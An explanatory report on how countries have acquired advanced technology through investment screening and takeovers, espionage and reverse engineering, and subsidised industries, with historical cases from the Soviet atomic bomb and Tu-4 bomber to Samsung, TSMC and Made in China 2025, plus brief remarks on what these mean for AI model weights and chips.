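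The European Union moved more slowly. Its first screening regulation, which took full effect in October 2020, let governments and the European Commission exchange information about foreign investments but did not require any country to screen them, according to CMS, a law firm. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to make screening compulsory in every member state for sectors that include semiconductors and AI. They also closed a loophole for foreign buyers that invest through an EU subsidiary. Parliament approved the new rules in May 2026, but they will probably not take effect until late 2027, according to Linklaters' *EU FDI Screening*. Final decisions stay mostly with national governments, so a buyer can still look for the most welcoming country.

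Germany itself never cut ties with China. Its first China strategy, published in 2023, described the country as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival, and called for reducing risky dependencies. Yet the government let the Chinese state-owned shipping company Cosco buy about a quarter of a container terminal in Hamburg, and as of May 2026 it had not banned Huawei from Germany's 5G networks.

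Chinese acquisitions also continued. MERICS and Rhodium Group's *COFDI Update 2026* (2026) found that Chinese investment in the EU and Britain rose 67 percent in 2025, to 16.8 billion euros, mainly because of takeovers. Investment was still far below its 2010s peak, and not every deal involves advanced technology. In July 2026, for example, the authorities were reviewing a Chinese bid for the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn, according to idowa's *Wie sich Kuka seit der Übernahme aus China verändert hat* (2026).

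### What ownership added

Buying a company clearly can move its technology abroad. In 2015, with help from state funds, a Chinese company bought Silex, a Swedish specialist in chips with tiny moving parts. Silex soon announced plans for a plant in China. According to the Centre for European Reform, chip designs with defence applications ended up in China after the Chinese purchase of Britain's Imagination Technologies in 2017. An owner, unlike a partner in a standards group, can decide where the next factory goes, which engineers train whom, and who receives the designs.

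Kuka is a weaker example of technology transfer than its fame suggests. Critics can cite the report by Blaugher and colleagues that its robot arms now automate Chinese military production lines. But a customer can often buy a robot without buying the company, so this is evidence of access to the robots, not of the ability to design them. Kuka's growth in China is also poor evidence, because more than half of the world's demand for robots is there and any large robot maker would pursue it. Defenders of the takeover are right that Augsburg still has Kuka's headquarters and a central role in production. Their case on technology is weaker, since hardly anyone outside the group can see what passes between Kuka and Midea. The small market shares of Estun, Siasun and Efort do not show whether Midea gained Kuka's skills, because those firms are Midea's competitors and had no claim on them.

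Much of what Midea bought was the skill of people who stayed in Augsburg. Moving that skill would have been slow and visible, so a promise not to take the intellectual property had some force. The buyer of an AI developer could copy the model weights within hours, and a similar promise would be very hard to check. Screening a sale before it goes through therefore matters more for AI than it did for robots. Shared standards, the other route, would give away about as little as they did in manufacturing.

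Europe is now trying to catch up with China in batteries. A leaked draft of the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act would require certain Chinese investors, including those in the electric car supply chain, to transfer technology and form joint ventures, much as China once required of Volkswagen. Germany and the Nordic countries have resisted it. The Chinese battery maker CATL has been negotiating with Spain to bring in 2,000 Chinese workers to build its plant in Zaragoza, which would mean fewer Spanish workers learn how to build one.

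## Espionage and reverse engineering

Buying a factory or a firm requires a willing seller and a government that allows the sale. When either has been missing, states have often taken the technology without permission. Espionage uses agents inside the leader's laboratories and companies to obtain secret documents or samples. Reverse engineering means taking apart a finished product, whether bought, captured or stolen, to work out how it was made.

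Espionage and reverse engineering mainly reduce the search for a design that works. Inventors try several approaches and abandon most of them, and a follower with the right documents can skip the failed ones. But the follower still has to make the thing. If a drawing specifies an alloy, somebody has to smelt it, build the tools that shape it and train people to use them. The speed of copying therefore depends heavily on how much of the supporting industry the follower already has or can force into existence.

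### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first, based on the American plutonium design, on August 29, 1949. Soviet spies had been at work long before the American test. According to the historian John Earl Haynes, in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, their best information came for a couple of years from Britain, which was exchanging atomic research with the Americans. Historians long knew of three Soviet spies inside the American program and identified a fourth only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times).

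Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the Soviet bomb program, could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. He proposed promising lines of research and made suggestions in seminars, and the others did the work themselves, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) in an account of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. This was a slow way to use stolen information, but it must have left Soviet physicists with a better understanding of the results than a set of instructions would have. Soviet leaders also felt little urgency until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Stalin then ordered a crash program and let Kurchatov have whatever he asked for, according to The New York Review of Books. Kurchatov, who by this time had Klaus Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos, decided to follow the American route.

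In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin blames Stalin's delay in building the atomic bomb on a shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians, rather than on physics. A trust under General Leslie Groves, the head of the American program, controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo, so Soviet prospectors had to search Central Asia for more. Stalin took industrial plant from Central and Eastern Europe to supply the chemical works the bomb required, and he could neglect an impoverished population without facing unrest.

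The uranium monopoly is an early example of a leading country withholding a scarce input. It slowed the Soviet program significantly, but only because few people had ever looked for uranium, which turned out to be reasonably plentiful. A country cut off from advanced chips cannot find a new supply by prospecting.

Estimates of the time that spying saved usually run from one to two years. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives that range for Fuchs and Theodore Hall, another spy at Los Alamos. American forecasts offer a rough check, since nobody can observe a Soviet program without spies. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered what another country would need, including talent, industry and ore, and concluded that it would take five years, or until about 1951. They did not allow for espionage, and the Soviet test came two years earlier. That gap fits the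 usual estimates, but the match could be luck, since Bethe and Seitz probably did not know about the uranium monopoly either. Groves, who did know, told the Senate in 1945 that a Soviet program run in complete secrecy would probably need 15 to 20 years. He had assumed that the Soviet economy would run under normal conditions, which it did not under Stalin.

In 1951 Soviet scientists tested a bomb that weighed half as much as the Nagasaki design and had about twice the explosive force. They had first copied that design, and they could improve on it soon afterward because they understood it.

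### Copying a bomber

The Soviet Union also needed an aircraft that could carry the bomb. In 1944, four American B-29s came down in Soviet territory after damage and other trouble on raids against Japanese targets. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber in the world, and the Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept all four. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy it within two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how Tupolev's staff dismantled one B-29, kept a second for reference, flew a third to train crews and took parts from the fourth, which had crashed.

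The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew on May 19, 1947, less than three years after the B-29 entered combat. By 1950 the Soviet air force had deployed more than 270 of them.

Copying the B-29 as the Tu-4 was difficult even with a perfect sample. According to CBS News, engineers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 drawings, and 900 factories and research institutes took part. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, so engineers had to decide for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. The finished aircraft still came within one percent of its target weight. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were harder to copy because Soviet chemists first had to find out what they were made of. The hardest part was the analog computer system that aimed the guns by remote control. Copying saved time but not money, as the Soviet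 Union spent more on the Tu-4 than on any earlier aircraft.

Stalin allowed almost no changes at first, because altering one part would force changes in others. Tupolev, who had already spent years as a prisoner, obeyed partly out of fear, knowing that the secret police might treat even a harmless alteration as treason.

The Soviet aircraft industry was also well prepared. It had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s and had built American Wright engines under licence for years. The Tu-4 used a Soviet engine whose cylinders resembled those of a licensed American one, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, so it did not need a copy of the B-29's engine. So earlier purchases had supplied some of the skill that made copying the bomber possible. The project also modernised Soviet suppliers, which had to learn to make parts that nobody in the country had made before.

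### Chasing IBM

Soviet planners tried the same approach with computers in the late 1960s. IBM's System/360, which reached customers around 1965, was a family of machines of different sizes that could run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible, and even two machines of the same model often differed. The planners decided to build a family called Ryad on the IBM pattern, although some Soviet specialists found copying degrading. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged the idea sound, because a proven design would avoid costly development and give Soviet users access to IBM's large software library.

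*Time* reported that Soviet agents evidently took an IBM 360 from West Germany. But public and proprietary IBM documents helped the developers of the Ryad computers more than IBM machines did, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980).

Ryad was hard to produce because it needed integrated circuits, multilayer circuit boards and magnetic disks, none of which Soviet industry made in quantity when the project began. The planners had wanted series production in 1970 and apparently hoped for 3,000 to 5,000 computers a year by 1975, but in 1973 the CIA expected only a few hundred in 1975. One mid-sized model cost about $1.2 million at the official exchange rate, while its rough IBM counterpart cost about $250,000. The analysts concluded that a stolen computer might have helped the Soviets build a prototype sooner, but did not reduce the work needed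 to get from the laboratory to mass production.

Soviet purchases had the same problem. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wires. The Japanese firm handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976, the year the firm itself stopped making such memory. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet base metals, since the Japanese equipment worked.

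Copying IBM also committed the Soviet bloc to IBM's future choices. Users with IBM-compatible programs needed new computers that could run them, and by the time engineers had copied one generation, IBM was selling the next. American analysts made several estimates of the resulting lag. The table's first row comes from the CIA's 1980 study, the second from a declassified assessment held by the National Security Archive, and the rest from the CIA's 1985 report.

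| Technology | Period of estimate | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers | Mid-1970s | About 7 years |
| Computing in industry and the military | 1976–1980 | Roughly 10 years |
| Mainframes, by date of first delivery | 1984 | 7–8 years |
| Mainframes, allowing for quantity, quality and cost | 1984 | About 11–12 years |
| Microprocessors | 1984 | 4–6 years |
| Memory chips | 1984 | 3–5 years |
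| High-performance magnetic disks | 1984 | About 10 years |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend. The clearest comparison is between the first two generations of Ryad, which each arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they were modelled on. The performance gap still kept growing because computers were improving so fast. In 1980 the analysts predicted that by the late 1980s Soviet organisations would be using machines like those of the early 1970s, a lag of roughly 15 years.

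Soviet chipmakers copied American microprocessors too, usually four to seven years after the originals, and adapted the designs to their own production methods. Western and Japanese companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. American manufacturers said that they had raised their yield, the share of chips that work, largely because high-volume production quickly exposed the steps that ruined chips. Low volume gave Soviet factories fewer chances to learn this way, and stolen designs could not make up for that.

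Copying may still have been the best choice open to Moscow. The analysts, who were working from outside with fragmentary information, also blamed rigid planning, secrecy between institutes and managers who cared mainly about output quotas. These problems would have hurt a purely Soviet design too. But conditions were clearly different for the Tu-4. In 1945 the Soviet Union already had a strong aircraft industry and needed one bomber model, whereas in 1970 it had a weak electronics industry and needed thousands of computers a year, with a better model every few years.

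### The Stasi's database

East Germany's copy of the IBM System/360 was among the closest and could run an unmodified IBM operating system. The East German secret police, the Stasi, left an unusually complete record of industrial espionage. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this record to estimate that without spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

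The 13.3 percent figure is a relative change in the ratio of East German to West German productivity. If East German industry was about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989, a 13.3 percent cut would have left it at about 30 percent. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital.

The working paper that preceded the article, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), also titled *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, explains the design in detail. The Stasi logged 189,725 items that its informants in the West sent between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source and some keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industries. They then tested whether an industry that received more stolen information closed its gap with West Germany faster over the next three years. Leaving out minor terms,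 they estimated this equation:

change in ln(W/E) = ρ × (items/output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × ln(W/E) + industry effect + year effect

W and E are an industry's total factor productivity in West and East Germany. The items counted are those that arrived in the previous three years, per million euros of East German output, and a negative ρ means that spying narrowed the productivity gap. The patent gap is a proxy for differences in the two countries' own research. The term with θ accounts for the tendency of laggards to catch up even without spying, and the last two terms control for constant differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year. In the published version, an increase of one standard deviation in stolen information reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF, a Washington think tank.

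The Stasi may have spied most in industries that were already about to catch up, so Glitz and Meyersson used only the information that could be predicted from where informants were already working in 1970, before later priorities could have influenced their placement. In a second test, they used the times when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both tests gave larger effects than the basic method. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed economies, which should not have benefited because they never received the stolen information, and found no systematic effect.

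The direction of the result is therefore fairly certain, but its size is less so. The 2017 version implied that relative productivity would have been about 6 percent lower without espionage, less than half the later estimate.

Most of what the spies sent seems to have been useless. From 1980 the Stasi graded many of the items and rated 2.8 percent of those "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the much larger group of average items had no detectable effect. The grades are an imperfect guide, since some low-rated items also seemed to help.

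Spying helped most where East Germany was already close behind. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap, each item of information had about three times the effect it had in the next quarter. In the quarter with the largest gap, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits absorptive capacity better than the advantage of backwardness, under which the industries furthest behind would have gained most.

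East Germany's large espionage effort in electronics did not close its wide productivity gap with West Germany. About two thirds of the intelligence items that Glitz and Meyersson could classify concerned computers and electronics. Yet West German productivity in that industry rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. They estimate that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without the spying.

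Spying also appears to have displaced domestic research. East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. Patents are an imperfect measure, however, because engineers who work from a stolen design have little of their own to patent, even if they are learning a lot. The Stasi counted the displacement as a benefit and claimed to have saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending. The historian Kristie Macrakis argued instead that the program ultimately failed because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs.

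In financial terms, the program looks like a bargain. Glitz and Meyersson put the gain in 1988 at about 4.6 billion euros, against a reported operating budget for the foreign intelligence service of some tens of millions of marks, though that budget leaves out what factories spent to use the information. Macrakis's case is stronger for frontier technology. In November 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 agents delivered both a chip and manufacturing information. The project still failed because East Germany lacked the means for such advanced production. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" but said it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

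### Does complexity protect the leader?

The Tu-4 was a copy of a propeller aircraft, and a modern fighter may be much harder to copy. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China has not Caught up yet*, argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that copying them is now harder, despite global trade, commercial parts and hacking. They note that before the First World War, Germany soon matched HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made earlier ones obsolete. China spent decades trying to match American stealth fighters and, in their view, had still not succeeded.

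A hacker might steal the drawings for a jet engine, but a factory needs the materials and machining skill to meet their specifications every time. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of failure is too high for the engine of a single-engine fighter. They wrote in The Washington Post that an imperfection of a tenth of a millimetre can make an engine stall.

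In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, published in The Diplomat, the political scientist Robert Farley objected that the *Dreadnought* and stealth are not alike. The *Dreadnought* rearranged existing technology, and Japan and the United States had thought of the idea before Britain built it. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a closer modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth. He also thought legitimate arms deals might spread military technology better than hacking does. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate over whether rising powers can still catch up by imitation in *Correspondence*, published in the journal *International Security*.

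Chinese aviation has since advanced. The J-10 and J-11B, fighters of the previous generation, once depended on imported Russian engines, according to National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal*. In 2019 the Gillis wrote that China had failed to make reliable, powerful fighter engines of its own. China displayed its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines in 2021, and in September 2025 its navy announced that another stealth fighter, the J-35, had taken off from and landed on the carrier *Fujian*.

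The forecast that complexity would long keep China out of this class of aircraft therefore looks wrong by 2026. The more modest forecast that copying would be slow and expensive has held up, since the J-20 entered service more than a decade after the American F-22. It is harder to say whether China has reached parity. A critic in National Security Journal's *I Have Studied Fighter Jets for 3 Decades* argues that poor workmanship compromises the J-20's stealth, but outsiders cannot easily measure that, or how many hours a Chinese engine lasts.

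China's missile programs support Farley's argument. Trimble notes in *Has China Caught Up To U.S. Fighter Engine Technology?* that since 2015 China has deployed an air-to-air missile with a longer range than Raytheon's most advanced one, and that it fielded a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon before the United States did. A country that copies foreign technology can still be first to field a new weapon. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capability to absorbing foreign technology, while noting that advanced technologies are difficult to copy.

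In AI, the argument that complexity makes a technology hard to copy applies to advanced chips, whose factories, like engine plants, must hold extremely fine tolerances, but not to files of model weights.

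## Subsidy and protected markets: Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Soviet chipmakers had American designs to copy but made too few chips to learn how to make them well. Governments in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan addressed low production by giving chosen firms money, cheap credit or a sheltered home market, so the firms could keep producing while their costs were above the world price. Economists call the reasoning behind this the infant-industry argument.

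The argument for subsidy depends on costs falling with practice. A new producer wastes material and time, and its engineers learn some of the reasons from each production run. If the state covers the losses long enough, the firm may get its costs down to those of its foreign rivals and stop needing help. But the firm may come to rely on the help, and officials can rarely tell from its own reports whether it is improving. Exports are a better test. A computer maker in Texas has no reason to favour a Korean chip, so a Korean firm that sells there at a profit has probably improved.

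### The learning curve

Economists usually write the relation between experience and cost as

cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is the number of units the firm has made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of Q cuts the unit cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), which is called the learning rate. With b = 0.322, the learning rate is 20 percent.

Suppose a firm's first million chips cost $100 each. At a 20 percent learning rate, the second million costs $80 a chip, the fourth $64 and the sixteenth about $41. If the world price is $20, the firm loses money on each chip until it has made about 148 million, and its losses total roughly $1.3 billion. If the price is $10, it loses money on each chip until it has made almost 1.3 billion, and its losses total about $6 billion. Established rivals also keep learning and can cut prices, so a government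 that backs a newcomer does not know in advance how much it will have to spend.

In chipmaking, most learning takes the form of higher yields. Producers of a new chip may have to throw away 90 percent of their output at first and less than 10 percent once they have experience, according to Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They studied 32 makers of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, from 1974 to 1992, and found an average learning rate of 20 percent. They had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated a rate of about 22 percent for factories that made chips to order between 2004 and 2019.

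A steep learning curve does not by itself justify a subsidy. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a firm that keeps everything it learns has good reason to bear the early losses itself. The state has a stronger case if lenders will not wait for the later profits, if other domestic firms learn from the first one, or if the government wants chip factories at home for security reasons. Irwin and Klenow found that firms did learn from each other, though a firm learned only about a third as much from a chip made by a competitor as from one it made itself. Foreign competitors learned as much as domestic ones, so a country that subsidised its own firms also helped their rivals abroad.

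The two studies disagree about whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable benefit in only two of seven DRAM generations. They concluded that the gains from promoting the industry may be short-lived, since a generation lasted only three to five years. Goldberg and colleagues found that experience did carry over, but their data identify each factory's country but not its firm. They also studied contract chipmaking, which may differ from memory. If Irwin and Klenow are right about DRAM, a latecomer can enter when a new generation arrives and everyone's costs are high. Seven new firms did so with the 64K chip, while five others left the market.

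### Japan's VLSI project

Japanese firms began making semiconductors in the 1950s with American technology. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided which firms could buy a foreign licence, and in 40 percent of cases it forced changes to the contract that favoured the Japanese side. Japan also kept major American chipmakers from investing directly, leaving licensing as a way for them to earn money there. In 1974, under pressure from Washington, it fully opened its market to imported chips, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Its memory makers were still behind the Americans then.

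In 1976 MITI launched a four-year project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with more than about 100,000 elements. The main aim was to match IBM's next generation of computers, so MITI invited only Japan's makers of general-purpose computers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The project cost about 73 billion yen, of which the state paid 29 billion, according to METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI.

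Researchers from the five companies and a state laboratory worked together on common problems, mainly how to print finer circuits and grow better silicon crystals. The companies still competed in selling chips. Nikon and Canon supplied equipment for the project but had no right to its research results. According to *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004), in its first years the project added research money worth 3 to 4 percent of Japanese chip sales. By one estimate, between a quarter and a third of the budget was spent on American equipment.

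Japanese firms overtook American firms in 64K chips in 1981 and had 80 percent of all DRAM sales by 1987, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Their share of the world market for all chips rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988.

It is hard to say how much of this the project caused. The project prepared for a switch to printing circuits with electron beams, which the industry did not need in the 1980s because optical lithography kept improving. Sigurdson reports that some company insiders thought the project had helped only the equipment makers. Japan's state telephone company, NTT, ran a parallel project and passed its designs for 64K and 256K chips to Japanese manufacturers. Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others, so faster learning does not explain their rise. Sigurdson attributes it to careful quality control, which raised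 yields, and to the willingness of large electrical companies to pay for chip factories out of their other businesses.

METI puts subsidies to the participating firms at no more than 0.3 to 0.5 percent of their sales, much less than Chinese chip companies received after 2009. This may understate the support for chipmaking, because the ministry has an interest in making its past support look small and the companies sold many things besides chips. Still, the figure suggests that most of the money for Japan's memory factories was private.

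### Samsung and DRAM

Samsung had been in the chip business for nine years when it made its first 64K DRAM in 1983. It bought much of the technology, including licences from Micron, an American memory maker, and Sharp of Japan in 1983, and from Intel in 1985 (주, 2019). Samsung built the factory in six months instead of the usual two to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle*.

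The table gives the lag between the leader's first working chip and Samsung's. The first three rows are rough figures from *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history of the industry, though The Asia Business Daily also gives four years for the 64K chip. The last row comes from *Jump to becoming*, an account by ETRI, the South Korean state research institute that worked with the companies on the 4M chip.

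| Chip | Date of working chip | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | December 1983 | About 4 years |
| 256K | October 1984 | About 3 years |
| 1M | July 1986 | About 2 years |
| 4M | February 1989 | About 1 year |

The working chip was not yet ready for volume production. ETRI reports that a month after the 4M breakthrough, engineers had raised the yield to only 20 percent.

Samsung lost heavily in its early years of making memory chips because prices collapsed. The price of a 64K chip fell from $3.50 at the start of the collapse to $0.35 in 1985. By the end of 1986 Samsung's chip company had lost more than $300 million, which exceeded its equity, and the parent group absorbed the losses. In 1987 a boom in personal computers raised demand for 64K and 256K chips enough for Samsung to recover its accumulated losses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim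 Ki-nam*.

South Korea's share of DRAM sales rose from 3 percent in 1987 to nearly 19 percent in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*. Samsung became the largest memory producer in 1993, ten years after its first 64K chip, and South Korea as a whole overtook Japan in 1999 (Shin (2015)). VLSI Research (2012) attributes South Korea's rise to its firms' higher yields and larger wafers, but also to Japanese weakness. Japan's memory makers had to repay bonds from the early 1980s while their banks were in crisis, and the yen had doubled in value against the dollar. Kim (1996) notes that the Korean firms reached the frontier in only a small range of products.

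### Taiwan's state laboratory and TSMC

Samsung could cover its chip losses with money from its other businesses. Taiwan had mostly small and medium-sized firms, so the state took the early risks. In the mid-1970s its Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) licensed chip technology from the American company RCA, and ITRI's electronics arm built a pilot factory with RCA's help. In the 1980s the electronics arm moved on to very-large-scale integration (VLSI) chips and learned to design circuits with software and to make the masks that carry circuit patterns.

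The government then moved this technology into companies by licensing some of it and turning parts of the laboratory into new firms, including United Microelectronics Corporation and, in 1987, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It also offered an industrial park, cheap loans and land, and tax breaks.

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. This suited a latecomer, because TSMC needed no successful products of its own. It could pool orders from many customers, which gave it more output to learn from. It also worked closely with those customers and its equipment suppliers on production problems. Taiwan now makes about 59 percent of outsourced wafers.

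Taiwan took much longer than Samsung to reach the frontier. TSMC began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, while Intel was still struggling with its comparable process. This was about four decades after the RCA licence and 31 years after TSMC was founded. TSMC had come close to the best manufacturers well before then, so a looser definition of parity would give an earlier date. Even by the shortest reasonable count, catching up took longer than most governments plan for.

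### South Korea's heavy industry drive

Memory chips may be a lucky choice of industry. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) studies a program that covered many industries at once. In January 1973 South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, announced a drive to build up steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The motive was military. Richard Nixon had declared in 1969 that American allies in Asia could no longer count on direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry with which to defend itself against the North.

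Before the drive, South Korea had given export incentives to all industries in much the same way. The drive favoured particular industries, mainly through credit. Subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic lending, at interest rates about five percentage points below those on ordinary loans. The drive wound down after 1979.

Lane compared the targeted industries with other manufacturing before, during and after the drive, from 1967 to 1986. Output in the targeted industries grew over 100 percent more, relative to its earlier level, and labour productivity was more than 15 percent higher. The targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to become competitive in world markets. Industries that bought their products expanded too, and Lane found no sign that the drive had deprived other industries of investment. Much of the improvement in exports came after the drive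 ended, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed it.

Some of the chosen industries might have grown anyway, since South Korean planners followed the pattern of Japan's earlier success. However, lenders did not expect it. In 1969 the World Bank blocked a steel mill, arguing that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. Lane also checked the result against the same industries in other countries. The larger uncertainty is about cost, because these effects do not show whether the credit would have earned more elsewhere. The data also end seven years after the drive did, whereas the costs in the counties around China's Soviet-aided plants took decades to appear.

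### Chinese shipyards

China's support for shipbuilding after 2006 is an example of a subsidy that increased output at a loss. The state had named shipbuilding a strategic industry, and within a few years China passed Japan and South Korea to become the largest producer. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates the subsidies at 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), inferring them from shipyards' costs because nobody publishes such figures.

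The subsidies raised China's world market share by more than 40 percent, and 70 percent of the expansion was business taken from Japanese and South Korean yards. But each 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders. Most of the money, 431 billion yuan, helped new firms enter the industry, for example through cheap land. Many of these firms were small and inefficient, and they stood idle when demand collapsed after the financial crisis. Subsidies for production and investment did better because they favoured large, efficient yards. Each yuan spent on them raised industry revenue by about 1.5 yuan, although revenue is easier to raise than profit.

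From 2013, the Chinese government directed support to a "White List" of approved yards. Returns improved, even though the list favoured state-owned firms over the most efficient ones. Barwick and colleagues also found no evidence that shipyards learned from each other's production, although such learning is a common reason for subsidising an industry. China may have had other reasons to subsidise shipbuilding. Cheaper shipping raised its trade by an estimated 5 percent, and its warship output grew severalfold over the same period.

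### The skeptics' case

Many similar programs have failed. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* notes that industrial policy in Latin America and Africa has a reputation for waste and for enriching well-connected firms. Barwick and colleagues, citing the economist Dani Rodrik, attribute the difference to how governments managed support. East Asian governments often tied it to performance, while Latin American governments had no way to drop firms that did badly.

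Rich countries have failed too. Europe answered the VLSI project with JESSI, a research program begun in 1989 with a planned budget of about $3.5 billion. Philips pulled out of most of it during a financial crisis, and Europe's share of the world chip market fell in the first half of the 1990s. Japan could not repeat its own success either. When its chip industry slumped in the 1990s, policymakers launched many projects modeled on the VLSI project (Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*), but Sigurdson found in 2004 that companies were increasingly looking for business partners instead of following national plans.

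The East Asian successes also owed a lot to American policy. Antitrust rules pushed American firms to share their technology, and many were willing to license it to companies in allied countries. Japanese firms shared much less with South Korean firms, which they expected to become competitors. In 1986 Washington pressed Tokyo into an agreement under which Japanese firms cut their chip output. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for 64K and 256K chips this had about the same effect as a 25 percent rise in Japanese costs. Some large buyers also turned from Japan to South Korea and Taiwan. Samsung was recovering from its losses in these years, so it probably gained from the dispute, though nobody has measured how much.

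Private money mattered more in Japan and South Korea than in Taiwan, where the state invested first and private investors followed. By the end of 1984 Samsung had put about 250 billion won, roughly $300 million, into its chip plants. But the South Korean government paid for most of the country's semiconductor research in the 1980s, and the loans of the 1970s had included electronics. Rich companies in Japan and South Korea were ready to lose money for years, but the record does not support the claim that these governments merely backed winners.

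Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. A government under an embargo can still pay for its firms' losses, and the firms can make enough chips to learn from if the home market is large enough. But subsidies cannot buy the help that RCA gave Taiwan and Micron gave Samsung.

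## Made in China 2025, target by target

South Korea's drive of the 1970s covered six industries, and Japan's VLSI project covered one. Made in China 2025, which China's cabinet published in May 2015, covered ten, and planners set dated targets for many of the products in them. Governments rarely publish such detailed targets. Several groups have since checked whether China met them and reached quite different conclusions, and economists have tried to determine how much of China's progress the plan caused.

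### The plan and its tools

China was the world's largest manufacturer in 2015, but its planners called its industry "large but not strong" because it depended on foreign countries for core technologies and advanced equipment. Made in China 2025 named ten sectors: information technology, including chips; machine tools and robots; aircraft and space equipment; ships and offshore engineering; railways; electric and other fuel-saving vehicles; power equipment; farm machinery; new materials; and medicines and medical devices. *The Cost of Technological Leadership* (European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, 2025) describes the plan as largely a repackaging of a 2010 program called Strategic Emerging Industries, with market-share targets added.

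An advisory committee published the detailed targets in October 2015 in a companion document, usually called the Green Book, after consulting 48 academics and more than 400 industry experts and representatives. The document contains more than 250 targets for market shares, domestic sourcing and new products. China's government says it is not binding, but foreign analysts treat it as semi-official because the targets are so specific and a vice premier, Ma Kai, endorsed them. According to Blaugher and colleagues, the targets for ships and high-speed rail mostly followed existing trends, while officials probably raised some others to fit the plan's overall goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in basic components and materials. For chips, the Green Book gave only a forecast, which analysts have since treated as a target.

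China had used most of the plan's tools before, but now used them on a larger scale. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025) reports that by 2017 China had nearly 800 government guidance funds, which invest state money in companies, and that the funds had a combined value of 2.2 trillion yuan. State investment through these funds grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020, and tax relief for innovation grew by almost 29 percent a year from 2018 to 2022. Direct grants grew more slowly than the economy, and companies outside the plan's ten sectors gained at least as much from them as companies inside.

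Public hospitals and state-owned companies favoured Chinese products, which pushed foreign firms to move production to China to keep their customers. Engineers at foreign firms' plants in China also gained skills they could use to compete with those firms. Engineers who had worked at Siemens's imaging plant in China founded United Imaging, now the country's leading maker of medical scanners.

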